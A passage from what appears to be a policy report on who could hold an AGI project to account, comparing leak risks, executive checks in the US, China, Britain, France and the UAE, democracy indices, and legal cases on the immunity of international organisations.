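| Permitted recipients | Managers, inspectors general and the intelligence committees; never the press | Managers, internal investigators and the Ethics Office; outsiders only under strict conditions |
| Independent judge | None over retaliation; review stays within the executive branch | Two tribunals, but they cannot review the Ethics Office's conclusions |
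| Remedy | Job or clearance restored and limited damages, if the agency's head agrees | Decision cancelled, or compensation normally capped at two years' net salary |
| Criminal exposure for going to the press | Up to ten years in prison for each count | Usually dismissal at worst, unless a national secrecy law applies |

Only some of the people in an international AGI project would have the UN employee's rights. Under Forethought's Intelsat plan, American companies might do most of the research, so their engineers would probably hold US clearances and be subject to the Espionage Act. Delegates on the board would be subject to their own governments' secrecy laws. Even the project's own staff could lose their advantage if the treaty required member states to prosecute leaks. The 1957 treaty that set up Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, requires each member state to treat a breach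 of Euratom's secrets as a breach of its own and to prosecute offenders in its courts.

### Leaks in several countries

The government of every member state in a joint project would have to know what it paid, how the board voted, what safety incidents the project reported and when anyone used a kill switch. Ministers would also hear of disputes over who could use the models. Other facts would stay in one place, such as the details of a training method or a host government's secret use of a copied model.

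If 200 people in one country know of an abuse and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If 200 people in each of nine countries know, the chance rises to about 83 per cent. The calculation ignores differences between countries and assumes that people decide independently, when in fact one harsh prosecution can frighten all of them. Still, the number of people who know is likely to matter more than anything else, and a joint project gives more people a reason to know.

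They also have different loyalties. In January 2003 the National Security Agency asked its British counterpart, GCHQ, to help spy on six undecided members of the UN Security Council before a vote on war with Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the request, and a British newspaper published it on 2 March. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004. The leak did not prevent the war, but the public learned of an American operation because a British employee objected to her own country's part in it.

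Publishers benefit from being able to work in several countries. In July 2013 *The Guardian* destroyed computers holding Snowden's files in London, while GCHQ technicians watched, after the government threatened legal action. The paper continued its reporting from New York, where a court order blocking publication was much less likely. A journalist in any founding state of an international AGI project could likewise pass a document to a colleague in the founding state with the strongest legal protections for the press.

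However, a leak from a joint body may be easier to dismiss, because when it helps one member's case against another, outsiders may judge it by who benefits. In 2019, internal documents leaked online from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons showed an inspector questioning its findings on an attack in Douma, Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, promoted them as proof of a cover-up, while Western governments stood by the findings. The organisation determined that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and in 2023 it concluded that Syria's air force had carried out the attack.

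The risk of leaks could also lead the strongest member to share less. Britain had helped build the atomic bomb, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut it off from American nuclear secrets. Congress passed the Act a few months after the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union. In an international AGI project, the United States could respond to a leak by telling the board only what the treaty required. Abuse by the project's managers, or by the board as a whole, would still be more likely to come out than in a national project. But if the American government secretly misused the project's computers on its own soil, the witnesses would mostly be Americans with security clearances, who would face the same penalties for leaking as the staff of a national project.

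## How do the checks in the United States compare with those in China and other states?

An American who leaked evidence of an abuse would risk prison, but a newspaper could print the evidence, and judges, legislators and voters could act on it. A Chinese engineer would risk a punishment at least as severe, and nobody outside the Communist Party would have the power to respond. The case for relying on national checks therefore depends heavily on which state builds AGI first.

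### Who could win

The United States is most likely to build AGI first, and China is the only other serious contender. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses public data on more than 500 machines and attributes about 75 per cent of their combined performance to the United States and 15 per cent to China. Britain, Germany and Japan have marginal shares. These figures exclude any machines that governments have kept secret.

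The gap between the largest single sites is wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, according to *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) found that Horinger had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. But it calculates that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so if both trends held, Horinger would by then have about 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

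China's main difficulty is making enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power that year.

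Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

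China could catch up in several ways. Its government could pool the country's chips, whereas American companies compete for theirs. If five American companies split their country's computing power equally, each would have about as much as all of China. Chinese spies might steal an American model's weights. The United States could also sell China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

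Britain and France are more likely to join another state's project than to win on their own. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. France has its own developer, Mistral, and plenty of nuclear power. Its net electricity exports in 2024 averaged about 10 gigawatts, roughly 60 times what Horinger's computers use. Both countries lack chips. Either could become a contender if someone found a way to train frontier models with far less computing, or if the United States cut off its allies and European governments pooled enough money to build a large project of their own.

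### China's formal institutions

China's constitution makes the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power. Its nearly 3,000 deputies can amend the constitution and dismiss the president, the chief justice and the head of the state's military commission. But citizens vote only for the lowest local congresses, each level chooses the one above it, and the Communist Party controls who can stand. The full congress meets for a week or two a year and has never rejected a bill the government put to it. In its best-known protest, in 1992, about a third of the deputies declined to support the Three Gorges Dam, but the project went ahead. In March 2018 the congress abolished the president's two-term limit by 2,958 votes to two.

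The constitution also protects courts from interference by "administrative organs, public organisations or individuals", but this list omits the Party. Party committees supervise judges, prosecutors and police together. In January 2017 the chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the "false" Western idea of judicial independence. Citizens bring hundreds of thousands of cases a year against government offices over matters such as land seizures, and they sometimes win, usually against local officials. But the law does not allow such suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, so a court could not stop a military AGI project that the Party's leaders had ordered.

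China's army belongs to the Communist Party. The Party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, with the same members and Xi Jinping as chairman of both. Six senior officers joined him on the commission in October 2022. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had expelled five of them or placed them under investigation. Whatever the reasons, the officers best placed to refuse an order from Xi could not protect themselves from being expelled or investigated under him.

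China's revised state secrets law took effect on 1 May 2024. It places all secrecy work under Party leadership and restricts foreign travel for people who handle secrets, including for a period after they leave the job. It also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked. An agency could apply that label to almost any embarrassing fact about an AI model. Passing state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases.

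The Party's propaganda department oversees newspapers and film, and a separate agency polices the internet and enforces rules from 2023 on what generative AI may produce. The rules are strict by international standards, but they cover only services offered to the public, so a model that the army or the Party used internally would be exempt.

### What restrains China's leaders

Chinese leaders have often had to bargain with each other. In 1987 and 1989, Party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. By the early 2000s, leaders usually retired at about 70 and served no more than two terms. The political scientist Andrew Nathan argued in *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003) that such norms had made the regime more orderly and durable than most dictatorships.

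Scholars agree that Xi faces fewer of these restraints than his predecessors did, but disagree about how strong the restraints were before him. Susan Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, described a return to personal rule after decades in which leaders had tried to prevent another Mao. Joseph Fewsmith (2021), in *Rethinking Chinese Politics*, thinks the norms were always weak and power always depended on personal networks. If Shirk is right, a later generation of leaders might restore collective rule. On Fewsmith's account, the restraint on an AGI project would depend on whether the leader had strong rivals at the time, and Xi has removed most of his rivals.

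Ministries and local governments can also obstruct the leadership. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg (1988), in *Policy Making in China*, found that decisions on large energy projects emerged from long bargaining between agencies that could not give each other orders. Local governments still do about 85 per cent of public spending, and Kyle Jaros and Yeling Tan (2020), in *Provincial Power in a Centralizing China*, argue that provinces have kept considerable freedom to pursue their own plans under Xi. A province might slow an AGI project by delaying a data centre or diverting its electricity to a local company. But local officials have little reason to care how Beijing uses the finished system, and no right to find out.

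The Chinese Communist Party's discipline commission punished 889,000 people in 2024. It can detain suspects for months without access to a lawyer, so the director of an AGI project would have good reason to fear it. But the commission reports to the Party's leaders, so it does not hold the top leader to account. Grant and Keohane call this kind of accountability hierarchical.

Fear of unrest does affect the leaders themselves. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compared social media posts before and after censors had reached them. Censors left much harsh criticism of officials in place, but removed posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government. In November 2022, protests against COVID-19 restrictions spread to many cities after a fire killed ten people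 in Urumqi, and the government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading quickly and the economy was suffering. The protesters had lived under the restrictions for almost three years, whereas a secret AI project might give people nothing to protest about until it was too late. AI could also make protests easier to predict and prevent.

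### Britain

The prime minister nominates the nine members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee from both houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. The committee can see classified material, but ministers can withhold some of it, and its inquiries mostly concern past operations. The prime minister can also remove passages from its reports and influence when they appear. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, seven months after a general election. The committee's remit covers the intelligence agencies and some related work in other departments, so an AGI project run by the science ministry, which houses Britain's AI Security Institute, might fall outside it.

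The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, solves part of the problem that defeated the claimants in *Clapper*. Complainants do not have to prove that anyone spied on them, because the judges can examine secret files and rule on facts that the government neither confirms nor denies. In February 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ's rules for receiving data from the National Security Agency had been unlawful until the government disclosed them in December 2014. In April 2025 it rejected the government's request to hide even the existence of Apple's case over access to encrypted data. However, complainants who lose usually learn only that the tribunal has not found in their favour, so they cannot tell whether the agencies spied on them lawfully or not at all.

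British ministers also have prerogative powers, inherited from the monarch, which they can use without a statute. These include making treaties and sending troops abroad. In August 2013 MPs voted against air strikes on Syria by 285 to 272, and David Cameron gave way although the law did not oblige him to. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes there without asking MPs. The courts can limit these powers. In September 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Boris Johnson had unlawfully suspended Parliament. But the courts are much more cautious about defence.

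A British government with a reliable majority can also change the law that a court relied on. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Rwanda was not safe for asylum seekers and blocked a plan to send them there. Five months later, Parliament passed an Act that required judges to treat Rwanda as safe. Unlike American courts, British courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the constitution. The Rwanda plan ended because the July 2024 election brought in a new government.

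### France

Article 16 of the French constitution gives the president more explicit emergency powers than an American president has. It applies when the nation's institutions, independence, territory or treaty obligations are under serious and immediate threat and the public authorities can no longer function normally. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses and the Constitutional Council, but does not need their consent. Parliament stays in session, and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly.

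Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four generals seized power in Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the emergency powers until 29 September. In March 1962 France's highest administrative court held that it could not review his decision to invoke them. Since 2008, the leader of either house, or 60 members of one, can ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions still apply. After 60 days the council examines the question without being asked, but in either case it only publishes an advisory opinion. A foreign lead in AI would hardly stop French institutions from working, so an honest reading of Article 16 would rule out using it to win an AI race, though a large cyberattack might give a president a better excuse.

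The French parliament had no body to oversee intelligence until 2007. Its oversight body now has four deputies and four senators, who may not examine current operations, working methods or exchanges with foreign services. Surveillance of people in France is checked more closely. Since 2021, if the prime minister approves surveillance against the advice of an independent commission, judges with access to the secret file must rule within 24 hours, and the surveillance normally cannot begin until they do.

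France's National Assembly can remove the prime minister but not the president. It brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024 and François Bayrou's in September 2025, while President Emmanuel Macron stayed in office. A military AGI project would probably answer to the president, who commands the armed forces and controls the nuclear weapons. Journalists can also face charges for publishing defence secrets. In September 2023 police searched the home of Ariane Lavrilleux, who had reported on French help for Egyptian air strikes on smugglers, and held her for 39 hours.

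### The United Arab Emirates as a host

The United Arab Emirates is unlikely to win the race to AGI with its own project, but it could hold much of the hardware for someone else's. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts, about 30 times Horinger's present power. The builder, G42, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

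In the United Arab Emirates, the rulers of the seven emirates choose the president. The 40-member Federal National Council can only advise. The rulers appoint half its members and select the voters who elect the other half. Political parties are illegal. In July 2024 a court sentenced 43 critics and activists to life in prison in a mass trial.

The main restraints on misuse of the campus would therefore come from abroad. The chips need American export licences, and American companies plan to run many of the chips. Those companies could cut off software and support if the hosts broke the terms, though they could not easily remove the machines. These arrangements protect American interests, but give people in the Emirates no right to object if their rulers use the models to watch them.

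### Five states, four questions

| State | Can a court stop the executive? | Can the legislature see secret programmes? | Can voters remove the government? | Can the press publish secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, as with the tariffs, but seldom when the evidence is secret | Yes, though sometimes only a few members | Yes, on fixed dates | Usually, but sources risk prison |
| China | Local officials sometimes, the Party's leaders never | Only as far as the Party allows | No | No |
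| Britain | Yes, unless Parliament changes the law | Nine members, with exceptions that ministers control | Yes, at least every five years | Often, but injunctions and prosecutions are possible |
| France | Yes, but not the decision to invoke Article 16 | Eight members, who may not examine current operations | Yes, with a presidential election every five years | Sometimes, with a risk of prosecution |
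| United Arab Emirates | Not the rulers | No, the council only advises | No | No |

The three democracies in the table have different weaknesses. Congress has the strongest legal right to information, but someone harmed by a secret programme has a better chance of a hearing in Britain than in the United States. None of the three lets its whole legislature see everything, but their citizens all have some way to challenge the government without its permission. Citizens of China and the Emirates have almost no way to do so.

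### What the indices measure

Two international indices try to measure how such rules work in practice. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,200 experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and political freedoms with a "liberal component", which covers checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these scores for 2025:

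| State | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank of 179 | Electoral democracy | Liberal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Britain | 0.69 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 155 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. It now classes the country as an electoral democracy, meaning that elections are still free and fair but checks and liberties fall short of the standard for a liberal democracy. The country's overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, the largest annual drop in American history. Much of the drop reflects weaker checks by Congress. The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while that for judicial constraints fell only from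 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues also list Britain among the countries where democracy is declining.

The American score may be too high or too low. V-Dem reassesses elections only in years that have them, so the 2025 score reuses the 2024 election ratings. It also predates the Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on tariffs and regulators, which would move the score in opposite directions. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise its "inflated language" about global decline and call the boundaries between its categories arbitrary, but they also describe the American fall as the year's "big story". *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Andrew Little and Anne Meng, 2024) found little global decline in measures that do not depend on judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic.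 That concern applies less to the United States in 2025, where the dismissals and defied spending laws are on record.

Other monitors also report a decline. International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026) puts the United States at 50-year lows. Between July and October, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one of eight areas stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern.

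The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index covers eight subjects, including corruption, public order and civil justice, and draws on the experiences of more than 215,000 ordinary people and some 4,100 responses from lawyers and scholars (World Justice Project, 2025). In 2025 the project ranked the United States 27th of 143 countries overall, but 36th for constraints on government powers. The US score for those constraints had fallen from 0.81 in 2016 to 0.63 (Business Law Today, *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*). China came 92nd overall with 0.48. In the 2026 index, published in October, Britain dropped from 14th to 18th with a score of 0.78, according to provisional figures (LawFuel, *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings*, 2026).

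China scores 0.48 from the World Justice Project but 0.04 from V-Dem because the former also gives credit for safe streets and working civil courts. The difference is even clearer for the Emirates, which led their region in the 2025 Rule of Law Index, ahead of Qatar with 0.62 (Gulf Today, 2025), yet rank 155th in V-Dem. An American company with a contract dispute in Abu Dhabi might get a fair hearing, which matters to anyone building a data centre there, but the Rule of Law score is little guide to how a dissident would be treated. V-Dem's liberal component is the better guide to whether anyone could restrain a government with AGI, though neither index measures oversight of secret programmes separately.

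### People without a vote

All these checks are available mainly to a state's own people. Even a project that the United States ran jointly with Britain and France would leave about 94 per cent of humanity without a vote, only slightly less than Bostrom's figure of 95.8 per cent for the United States alone. Some residents are also excluded. Non-citizens cannot vote in American federal elections, and about nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners. Britain lets Irish and many Commonwealth citizens vote in general elections, but only if they live there.

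Foreigners sometimes have rights in court instead. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's protection against unreasonable searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico without a warrant. European courts have given foreigners more protection. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld complaints against Britain from two men living in Florida and Berlin, because any interception of their messages would have taken place in Britain. By the same reasoning, foreigners might be able to complain about a model that analysed their messages in Britain. But these rulings protect only privacy, and would not let anyone abroad object to an AGI project that took their job or strengthened an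 army they feared.

Foreigners can also gain rights when their governments bargain for them. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. The EU had leverage because American companies needed the data, and in October 2022 President Biden responded by creating a review court inside the executive branch to hear Europeans' complaints. The court is open only to people from places the attorney general has designated, all of which are in Europe. A president can revoke the order that created it.

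## Who can hold an international body to account in law?

Foreigners have few rights against another state's AGI project, but they can at least try to sue in that state's courts. An international project might be beyond the reach of every national court, even in the countries that founded it, because most international organisations are immune from lawsuits. Anyone they harm depends on whatever remedies the member governments chose to create.

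### Why the immunity exists

An international organisation needs some protection from its members. If judges in one member state could overrule it, that state would gain control over decisions that all the members had made together. For example, the governments behind a joint AGI project might vote to hold back a dangerous model, and a customer might then persuade a court in California to order its release. The host country is the greatest worry because its police can reach the staff, bank accounts and machines.

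The UN Charter of 1945 requires members to give the UN whatever immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes. A convention the UN adopted the next year went much further, giving it immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it in a particular case (United Nations, 1946). In return, Section 29 of that convention obliges the UN to provide some way of settling contract disputes and other private claims. The *Convention on the privileges and immunities on the specialized agencies* (United Nations, 1947) extended similar protection to bodies such as the World Health Organization.

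Headquarters agreements between an organisation and its host country settle the practical details. Under the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States, American officials may not enter the UN's grounds in New York without the secretary-general's consent, and three arbitrators decide any dispute about the agreement. A similar agreement for an AGI project would stop the host's police from seizing a server, or from collecting evidence if the project's managers had committed a crime.

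A 1945 American statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, but lets the president withhold or withdraw it from any of them. According to the Supreme Court opinion in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), reproduced by FindLaw, presidents have limited the immunities of Interpol and Intelsat. Intelsat is the model for Forethought's plan. If a joint AGI project relied on that statute alone, the president could remove its protection without asking the other members. To prevent this, the treaty would have to grant the immunity itself, in a form that binds American judges.

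### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010 the UN sent peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was spreading, to a base beside a tributary of Haiti's Artibonite River. Sewage from the base contaminated the river, which tens of thousands of people used for water. The epidemic killed an estimated 10,000 people and made close to a million more ill, according to a court filing in *LaVenture et al v United Nations*.

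Victims of cholera in Haiti asked the UN for compensation in 2011. The UN replied in February 2013 that it could not receive their claims, because considering them would require a review of political and policy matters. Lawyers then sued in New York on behalf of 5,000 victims (Mcfadden 2016, *US appeals court upholds UN immunity from Haiti cholera suit*). They argued that the UN had forfeited its immunity by breaking its promise in Section 29 to provide a way of settling such claims.

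The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016). The judges read the convention's one stated exception to immunity, an express waiver, as ruling out any others. They declined to consider whether the UN had broken the convention so seriously that it could no longer rely on it, because only a state could raise that objection and none had. The US government had asked the court to uphold the immunity. Private claimants therefore cannot force the UN to provide the procedure it owes them.

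Philip Alston, who advised the UN on human rights, called its position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". *Case of the Day* (2016), a post on the lawyer's blog Letters Blogatory, argues that the ruling proved Alston wrong about the law, but agrees that the UN ought to offer some remedy. In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised and proposed a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims. By 2020 governments had contributed about 5 per cent of that sum, and the UN had chosen community projects over payments to individuals. In the *LaVenture* case, other victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by promising in general terms to pay for damage that peacekeepers cause. They lost too, because a waiver must concern a particular case.

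### Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. A small Dutch battalion under UN command failed to stop them. Relatives of the dead sued the UN and the Netherlands in Dutch courts, which held that the UN was immune.

The relatives then argued that the Netherlands had denied them access to a court. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that no other court or UN procedure could hear the claim against the UN, but still upheld the UN's immunity. The court reasoned that if national courts could judge military operations authorised by the Security Council, individual states could interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace. It upheld immunity even though the allegation was as grave as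 genocide. A committee of the Council of Europe (2017) explained that the court has been stricter in employment disputes, where it asks whether staff have "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights.

The claim against the Netherlands partly succeeded, as the Dutch Supreme Court's *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019) describes. The battalion's acts counted as the UN's until the evacuation began on 12 July. After that, the Dutch government had effective control of the soldiers and was responsible for their acts. The soldiers failed to give about 350 men sheltering in their compound the choice to stay. The court estimated that staying would have given the men a 10 per cent chance of escaping the Bosnian Serbs, so it ordered the state to pay 10 per cent of their relatives' losses.

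If a joint AGI project harmed someone, the victim's lawyers would likewise look for a government that had taken control at the critical moment. They would need records of who gave which order, which would probably be secret.

### A power station in India

In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The IFC's internal audit found that the plant's owner had not followed the environmental plan in the loan agreement and that the IFC had supervised the project badly. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in 2015, relying on the audit.

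In February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the IFC did not have absolute immunity. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but people can now sue them over some commercial activities. The Court held that the immunity of international organisations had narrowed along with that of foreign governments. The IFC warned that one member's courts would second-guess the collective decisions of the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the worry "inflated", because an organisation's charter can provide for a different level of immunity, as those of the UN and the International Monetary Fund do.

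The villagers still lost. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that the exception for commercial activity in the United States did not apply. IFC officials had approved and supervised the loan in Washington, but the conduct at the core of the lawsuit was the plant's damage in India. The villagers also relied on a clause in the IFC's charter under which "actions may be brought" against it, but the court had already decided in 2017 that this did not waive immunity from their claims. They asked the Supreme Court to review both points, and it refused in April 2022 (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*).

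A joint AGI project could escape a lawsuit in the same way if it approved a model in Washington and a foreign company then used it to hurt people abroad. An American victim would have a better chance. American law also allows some claims against foreign governments for injuries inside the United States, but not when the injury results from a discretionary decision, and a decision to release a model might well count as one.

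### Remedies inside the organisations

Since national courts can do so little, organisations have created procedures of their own. They vary widely in what they can order.

| Procedure | Who can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | People whom a Bank project has harmed or may harm | Report on whether the Bank broke its own policies |
| UN internal auditors and investigators | Anyone may send a report, but the office chooses its cases | Recommend discipline, recovery of money or referral to national police |
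| Staff tribunals | Employees, about their jobs | Cancel a decision or order compensation |
| Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida sanctions list | People and organisations on the list | Recommend removal, which takes effect unless Security Council members intervene |

The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993 after protests over a dam on India's Narmada River. Its three members each serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank afterwards, so they gain nothing by pleasing its managers. But the Bank's board decides what to do about their findings, and the panel cannot award compensation or stop a project. In 2000 the panel found that the Bank had broken several of its policies in a plan to resettle nearly 58,000 farmers in western China, on land that Tibetans and Mongols used. China withdrew its request for Bank funding and said it would pay for the resettlement itself.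 A member of an international AGI project could respond to criticism in the same way if it had enough chips of its own.

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services audits the organisation and investigates misconduct. It reports to the General Assembly as well as the secretary-general, who may comment on its reports but not change them. The secretary-general can still influence the office in other ways. In 2010 the departing head of the office, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, accused Ban Ki-moon, then secretary-general, of undermining its independence, partly by blocking her choice of chief investigator. His staff replied that she had not followed the rules on considering female candidates.

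Staff tribunals can make binding rulings, but their awards are usually modest. FICSA's *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review*, compiled for a federation of staff associations, lists an award of 30,000 Swiss francs for harassment at the World Health Organization. Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade* that in February 2026 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) awarded three months' salary each to two former deputy heads of the World Trade Organization, whose contracts its new director-general had ended in 2021. Either sum would be negligible for a large AI project, and nobody outside the staff can bring a case.

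### How Yassin Kadi's lawsuit put pressure on the Security Council

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. Every UN member must freeze the assets of those on the list and refuse them entry. The committee meets in private, and it gave Kadi no hearing and showed him no evidence. The European Union applied the sanctions through its own regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU's courts.

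A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that the Security Council required. The EU's highest court disagreed on 3 September 2008. It claimed no authority over the Council, but held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Council resolution. It found that the EU, in freezing Kadi's assets, had violated his rights to defend himself and to go to court, and had restricted his property without a fair procedure. The judges gave the EU three months to correct this. The EU sent Kadi a summary of the accusations and kept his assets frozen. In July 2013 the court ruled for him again, because the EU needed evidence for at least one of the accusations and had none.

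European governments could not easily obey both the UN Charter and their own courts. Several had already been pressing for a fairer procedure, and the first *Kadi* judgment made their case much stronger. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. Since June 2011, any name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list by this route in October 2012, nine months before his final court victory.

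Of the first 100 cases to complete this procedure, 70 ended in removal and 30 in refusal, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson. That is a high success rate for people accused by governments of links to terrorism. The Ombudsperson still cannot compensate people for the years when their money was frozen or force a government to share its intelligence, and the post stood empty for almost a year from August 2017. Other sanctions lists have only weaker procedures. The Al-Qaida list remains in force, and the committee amended 21 entries in August 2026, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026).

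Kadi had leverage because the Security Council needed national governments and the EU to freeze his money, and courts could review what they did. The founders of a joint AGI project would also need national law to ban frontier training elsewhere, so a company that lost its business could challenge the ban in its own country's courts. But when the project ran a model on its own machines, no government would have to do anything that a court could review.

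### Equivalent protection

The European Court of Human Rights has a test for cases in which a state carries out an organisation's orders. In May 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that Bosphorus, a Turkish airline, had leased from Yugoslavia's national carrier. An EU regulation applying UN sanctions against Yugoslavia required Ireland to do so. Bosphorus lost most of the value of its lease, although it had done nothing wrong.

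In June 2005 the court held that states cannot escape their human rights duties by handing powers to an organisation. But if the organisation's protection of rights is at least equivalent to that of the European Convention on Human Rights, the court presumes that a state complied with the convention when it did no more than the organisation required. A claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient". "Equivalent" means comparable, not identical, and covers the procedures for enforcing rights as well as the rights themselves. The EU had courts that could hear such claims, so Ireland won.

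The test gives governments a reason to build a proper court into an AGI treaty. Without one, any founder bound by the European convention could have to defend in the Strasbourg court everything it did for the project. But only three of the nine founders in the Intelsat plan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, have joined the convention, and a claimant would have to show that one of them had itself acted. As in Khaled El-Masri's case against Macedonia, the Strasbourg court might be able to hold responsible a state that helped, but not the state that did most of the harm.

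### The removal of José Bustani

An organisation that ordinary people cannot sue may still be weak against a powerful member. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and verifies the destruction of chemical weapons. Its members re-elected him by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. The United States asked him to resign in early 2002.

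American officials accused Bustani of poor financial management, damaging staff morale and taking on roles that were not his. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there a year before the American invasion. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later said that Iraq was irrelevant to Bustani's job, but former American officials disputed this, according to the Sun Journal. The management complaints may have had some basis, since the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year, though Bustani blamed this on the United States for keeping the budget too small.

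In March the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to call for his resignation. The motion won 17 votes, well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of the whole membership, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An OPCW official told Brugger (2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*) that the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, had implied that it would withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed. Some governments may have voted against him to save the organisation's inspections.

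Bustani complained to the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW argued that its head was not an ordinary staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision, which a staff tribunal could not review. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political and the organisation's highest body takes it. It reasoned that if members could dismiss a director whenever they liked, every official would be vulnerable to political pressure. It accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair procedure before an independent body, which Bustani had not had. The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded him his pay up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

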